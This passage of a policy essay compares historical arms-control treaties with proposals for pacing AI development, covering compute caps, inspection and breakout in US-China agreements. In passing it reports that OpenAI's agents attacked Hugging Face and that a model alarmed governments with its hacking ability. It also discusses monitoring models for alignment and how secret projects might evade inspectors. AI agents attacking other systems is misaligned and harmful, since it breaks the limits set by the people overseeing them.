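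China objected that equal percentage cuts were unfair to a weaker state. If one state spent 100 and another 20, a 10 percent cut would leave them with 90 and 18, and the weaker one would be no safer. Western governments objected that nobody could check the cuts. The Soviet Union published a single figure for its defence budget, and Western experts suspected that the figure left out other military spending. The British delegate, Sir Donald Maitland, called the proposed cuts "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity". According to Hansard (1977), Britain later supported a UN study of how to compare budgets.

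Soviet diplomats distrusted such studies. In 1964 one of them pointed out that the League of Nations had spent years on technical questions and then failed to prevent the Second World War. That criticism of the League was fair, but the Soviet Union offered no other way to check its own proposals. Becker argues that a spending limit requires even more information than a limit on weapons. Satellite photographs can reveal missile silos, but they don't show how much a ministry spends.

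Informal cuts were easier to arrange. At the end of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated small cuts to their military budgets, but Becker thinks both intended to make them anyway for other reasons.

President Donald Trump revived the idea in February 2025, saying he would propose that the United States, Russia and China halve their military budgets, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Floats Proposal To Cut Defense Spending In Half*. Russian President Vladimir Putin liked the idea, but a Chinese spokesman gave no direct answer, according to *Putin Says Trump’s Proposal To Halve Military Spending Is a ‘Good Idea’*. But Trump's budget request of April 2026 was the largest for defence in decades, according to Mascaro and Freking (2026). In May, he said he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping but did not claim that anyone had made a commitment, the Arms Control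 Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports.

### Battleships and cruisers

Negotiators had more success with warships, which are hard to hide and take years to build. Three years after Germany's defeat in the First World War ended one naval race, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting another. The cost made restraint attractive. Japan's navy took up about a third of the national budget in 1921. The US Congress voted overwhelmingly for a resolution calling for naval cuts, which forced President Warren Harding to call a conference, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

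US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies immediately stop building battleships and scrap 66 that they had built or begun. The US Navy's General Board protested in vain, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. In February 1922, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited their battle fleets. Its stated aims included reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

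The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans would have to shrink theirs, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also obtained a ban on new American fortifications in the Philippines and Guam.

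The Washington Naval Treaty saved money. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in fiscal year 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, though partly because of demobilisation after the war. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons, and the calibre of its guns, to eight inches.

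Navies therefore put more effort into large cruisers, and designers tried to fit as much power as possible into the permitted tonnage, according to Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington*. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its empire but could not afford that many of the largest kind. It sought lower size limits at conferences in 1927 and 1930, Weapons and Warfare reports. At the 1930 conference in London, the three largest naval powers agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. They also agreed not to start building replacement battleships until after 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

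The limits lasted only as long as Japan accepted a smaller navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty and walked out of another London conference in January 1936. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the US Naval Institute, dates the start of a new naval race to the failure of that conference. Still, the Washington treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, which no budget proposal had done.

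### Missile defence and missiles in 1972

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Each country could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each site. They also signed a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Each government could use satellites to count the other's launchers, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

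Cost helped make a limit on missile defences attractive, but it was not the main argument. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the price of a large system at $40 billion. He said the country would gladly pay several times as much for one that worked, but that the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to get through it. In Richardson's terms, the rival's reaction worried him more than the burden. Congress was also sceptical, and in August 1969 an attempt to stop a smaller American system failed in the Senate only on a tied vote.

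Experts disagreed about why the Soviet Union wanted arms control. Davis (2012), in an essay written during the Cold War, describes one view that it wanted to relieve its economy and another that it hoped to gain military superiority while the West held back. Both could be true, since a state can save money on one weapon and spend it on another.

The treaty on defences prevented some spending. The United States built only one site and closed it in 1976, within months of completing it. But Becker told Congress in *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure* (1977) that the 1972 agreements had not reduced either side's spending on strategic forces.

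The interim agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, much as the Washington treaty had not limited the number of cruisers. By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, raising their warhead total from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher. SIPRI (1974), a Stockholm peace research institute, saw little progress in disarmament at the end of 1973 but thought the agreements had considerably improved relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

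### How a loose cap can raise spending

A cap can increase total spending even if everyone obeys it. Che and Gale show this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) with a contest between two lobbyists for a prize such as a government contract. Each chooses how much to spend without seeing the other's choice. The higher spender wins, and both lose what they spent. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

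Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 40 to the weaker. The weaker side will never spend more than 40, so the stronger side could win for certain by spending just over 40. This discourages the weaker side, which spends nothing 60 percent of the time. The stronger side can therefore usually win with less than 40. Che and Gale's formulas give the following results.

| Cap on each side | Stronger side's average spending | Weaker side's average spending | Total | Stronger side's chance of winning |
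|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 28 | 80% |
| 19 | 19 | 19 | 38 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

With a cap of 19, the stronger side can no longer outbid a rival that spends the full 19. If both spend 19, each has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 20 to the weaker side, so it gains 1 by spending up to the cap, and total spending rises from 28 to 38. With a cap of 10, the weaker side also spends up to the cap, but the total falls to 20. In this example, only a cap below 14 saves money. A cap between 20 and 40 changes how the two sides spend but leaves the expected total at 28.

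The stronger side also has no reason to accept an equal cap, because its expected gain, net of spending, is 60 without a cap but 31 with a cap of 19 and 40 with a cap of 10. Unequal caps work better. If the stronger side may spend 20 and the weaker 12, a ratio of 5:3, expected total spending is about 11. The stronger side's expected gain rises to 88, while the weaker side's stays at zero, as it was without a cap. The weaker side would therefore need something else in return, as Japan did at Washington.

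A cap does not have this perverse effect when the two sides are equal. If the prize is worth 100 to each, they spend 100 in total without a cap, and any cap below 50 per side reduces that. The effect also depends on how decisive spending is. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 to one side and 40 to the other, but each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Total spending is then 28.6 without a cap and 27.6 with a cap of 19 per side. The stronger side could never be sure of winning, so the cap takes less away from it.

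Other economists have narrowed the result further. Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the total expected before anyone knows how much each side values the prize. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, let lobbyists exceed the cap at an extra cost. Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, accept that a cap has no effect in that model if the cost rises without a sudden jump. A treaty may therefore change little if states can evade it at little extra expense.

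Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could increase total spending and bring an innovation sooner. In a technology race where a clear leader discourages a laggard from trying, a generous cap, equal for both sides, could draw the laggard back in and leave both with less time to make the technology safe. Their model does not include safety, however, so it cannot show whether the two sides would spend the extra money on speed or on precautions.

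### Accidents under a cap

A spending cap lets each state choose what to cut. In 1964 a Soviet delegate presented this as an advantage, saying that each government would be "master in his own house". But a government could then have cut its safety inspectors instead of its missiles.

When a treaty limits the tonnage of warships and commanders still want the same firepower, designers may reduce the margin of safety to fit it. The London naval treaty of 1930 exempted most small warships under 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats below that limit and gave them heavy weapons. In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm, killing 100 of its 113 crew. In September 1935 a typhoon tore the bows off two Japanese destroyers whose builders had saved weight in the hulls. The navy then had to strengthen its ships and remove some of their weapons. The treaties did not force Japan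 to take these risks, and the British and American navies had no comparable losses.

The limits on missile defence may have made accidents less likely. The American interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the government had planned to put some of them near cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Residents protested, partly because they feared an accidental explosion. President Richard Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities in 1969, three years before the treaty. The treaty then kept the number of interceptors small, although its main purpose was to stop each side from building more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

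The two governments dealt with accidents more directly in an agreement of September 1971, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* lists among their arms control measures. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, to warn the other at once of an accident that might lead to nuclear war, and to announce in advance any missile test beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement did not limit weapons or spending, so neither side had to give up a military advantage to sign it. It also did not require outside inspectors to check the safeguards, so it is hard to know how much they improved.

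## Limits on the speed and computing power of AI development

Negotiators limited battleships and missile launchers but failed to cap military budgets, partly because they could count ships and launchers but not spending. Most people who want to restrain AI development today also propose limits on compute or speed rather than spending. Some proposals would bind companies and others would bind states.

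### Money, compute or speed

Hardly anyone suggests capping spending on AI. In an interview quoted by Das (2026) in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that lowering the funding was possible but would probably take new rules, because AI attracts investors. He doubted it would do much good. A dollar cap would also loosen over time if the same sum bought more computing power each year.

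Compute is easier to measure, and the AI Futures Project proposes basing an agreement between the United States and China on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises this proposal, called Plan A. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters of chips.

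Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on chips alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore works from a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence by both controlling chips and banning some research.

A government can also use compute to decide which models need testing, without limiting how much compute anyone may own. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under this proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up the other dangers.

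Proposals to limit speed are newer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

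The signatories did not all agree on what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

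Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, which might require the US government to waive antitrust law, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, Das reports.

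In November, Amodei added a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's own trial rule sets a wait of 14 days. If a company can keep using its older models for research during the wait, the delay slows it down only to the extent that the new model is better at research.

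### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

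The two-page accord has four layers of control and audit:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

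The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so it carries no penalty for companies that don't meet its terms. None of the four layers limits the speed of AI development. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

A company could therefore pass every audit and still race, but the auditors could make a later agreement on speed easier to keep. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are more likely to hold each other to a safe pace if they can see each other's internal progress. An auditor could confirm that progress without publishing how the company achieved it.

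### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about dangerous AI but not to limit it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at their first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

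The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that only the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

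In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China were establishing a channel for dialogue on AI and expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Like the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the channel does not require either side to give up an advantage.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments could share AI incidents, they would have to require their own companies to report serious ones and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

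Britain is seeking a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to his office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could do all of this without slowing its AI development.

### Slowing down while a rival races

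Without an international agreement, a government that limits how fast its own companies develop AI must account for a rival that sets no such limit. In Gan's earlier model, which had no foreign rival, a common rule for American companies cut the risk of catastrophe to 6 percent. Gan now adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind. If the American companies followed the same rule, the rival would overtake the leader after about 14 months.

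The effect of a speed limit then depends on when it slows development. Gan finds the following risks that either country will cause a catastrophe.

| Rule in the leading country | Risk of catastrophe while the rival races |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Slow down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Use only AI models from some months earlier for research | 87% |
| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% |
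| Pause once for 12 months but continue safety research | 29% |

The ceiling and the rule about older models both make the leader's AI safer. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the rival catches up and both countries run highly dangerous systems at once. The fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days resembles the rule about older models, although Gan did not test a wait of that length.

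These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country completes its AI, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the rival's development remains dangerous afterwards, a country acting alone can do little to reduce the risk, which is 99 percent without a rule and 94 percent with the 12-month pause.

### Why a pause weakens with time

An agreement would let both countries pause for longer. In Gan's model, the leader loses its lead if it pauses alone for more than 12 months. If both countries pause for 24 months and continue safety research, the risk falls to 7 percent, again assuming that the danger ends with the first to finish. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 percent.

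The agreement lasts only as long as neither country expects to gain from a breakout. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

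But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's other models, and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after two years has four times the research capacity it started with and catches up in 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' AI hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to detect the breakout and respond.

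Gan then asks how much inspection the agreement needs. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors discover it in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. With a probability p of timely discovery, a breakout does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 32 percent. If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month and have w months to do it, the probability is

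p = 1 − e^(−mw).

When w halves, m must therefore double to keep the same deterrent. Inspection costs each country 27m, which gives these results.

| Months into the pause | Months a breakout needs | Cost of inspection to each country | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

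At month 18.9, the payoff from pausing falls to 1.0, the same as from racing. After that, neither country would pay for enough inspection to deter the other.

The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, because a safer pause is worth more to both. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader resumes on schedule. If inspection costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

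Cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A pause in research that leaves compute uncapped gives each country a steadily growing ability to break it. Gan does not model a cap on compute, but the equations imply that if neither country could add chips after the pause began, a breakout would take about 15 months whenever it started, and the agreement would not weaken with time.

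The level of the cap also matters. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement to work at the original cost of inspection. A freeze at existing levels would therefore be more stable than an equal ceiling that the follower could grow into. But a freeze would keep the follower behind in compute, which gives it a reason to refuse or to want something in return. China objected to equal percentage cuts in military budgets for a similar reason.

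### What the dates depend on

The dates come from an invented example. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection, and took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Growing compute shortens the time to respond in every variation Gan tries, but the dates change a great deal.

An important assumption is that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out. If growing compute also shortens this time, cooperation may end at month 12.4. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the model could resume after the full 36 months and still finish first. The example therefore fits best if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

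The payoffs also assume less danger than the rest of the model does. When Gan uses the 75 percent scenario instead, no agreement works at the start. Racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than respond by racing, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a response less dangerous, so cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, racing is less dangerous and the countries will accept inspection only at the very beginning.

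Plan A's pause would last 60 months. It would start with more advanced AI than Gan's pause would, so Gan's dates do not apply to it directly, but its inspections would still have to get better or cheaper as the countries' stocks of chips grew.

### Sharing technology with the laggard

A leader could instead share other discoveries with the laggard to give it a reason to stay out of the race, as in Stafford and Trager's pact.

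Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader paid once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid every year, it would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. The laggard also gets technology the leader has already tried, so it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

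When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A leader far ahead has little reason to share, and a laggard close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Stafford and Trager find that pacts can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They acknowledge that American security guarantees and other alliances also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons, and that some critics think civilian help spread weapons technology.

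The same danger is greater with AI, because one system can do both civilian and military work. In Gan's model, sharing that system would also bring the laggard closer and shorten the time to respond to a breakout. Sharing safety research is better. In the version of the model where the rival's development remains dangerous after the leader finishes, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent risk of catastrophe. That risk falls to 47 percent if the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

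Trump, however, does not want to share the country's technological lead with China, VOA reports. Amodei supports talks with China but would keep the limits on chip exports and do more to stop the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures allow more time to respond but leave the United States with less to offer in the kind of deal Stafford and Trager describe.

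### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. Satellites can detect them, as they could detect missile launchers in the Cold War. Only a few companies, such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Chips already in use are harder to trace, especially those smuggled into China.

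A satellite cannot show what a chip is computing, but inspectors at a declared site could review training runs and the requests users send to models, or make the chips run only approved models. Scher lists these among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research and notes that some are not ready for use.

Secret research is the hardest to detect. About half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

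Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments could interview them, pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to those who report a secret project. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial wrongdoing. But AI systems may soon do most AI research, and a government can copy and hide them more easily than it can hide a team of scientists.

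Some of the methods have worked in other fields. Since 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant, but a rival power is less likely to accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no country has used this right.

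Inspectors could be fairly confident about the number and size of large data centres, less confident about what the chips inside them were doing, and least confident that nobody was running a small secret project. This favours limits on compute over limits on research.

### Incumbents, breakouts and secrets

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want limits to keep out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. He also objects that Amodei wants to give officials power over AI without explaining who would control the officials.

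Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this. The tests would apply only above a compute threshold, which spares small companies. The government could block a model only because of the four named dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. A speed limit also reduces the leader's lead. But a newcomer that grew past the threshold would face the same rules as larger companies with fewer lawyers to handle them, and companies with an antitrust waiver could use safety as an excuse to delay products that threatened their profits.

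Others doubt that a slowdown would hold. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Das that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds. But if a country miscalculates and tries anyway, its breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much inspection, more than either country in the example would pay for.

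Inspection could also expose secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model counts only the resources needed for inspection, so a country that feared spying would find the agreement less attractive than it is in the model. Scher proposes that an AI review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Each side would then have to trust that the AI had seen the right code and that nobody had tampered with it.

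Some politicians think a speed limit is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. A permanent international ban would need at least as much inspection as a pause, and a frustrated party would have no date when it could expect to resume development.

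In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress favour preparing before that argument is settled, using measures that would have few downsides if the dangers proved exaggerated. Better ways to count chips and inspect data centres would fit that description. Building trust in them would take years, though, and both countries are adding chips in the meantime.
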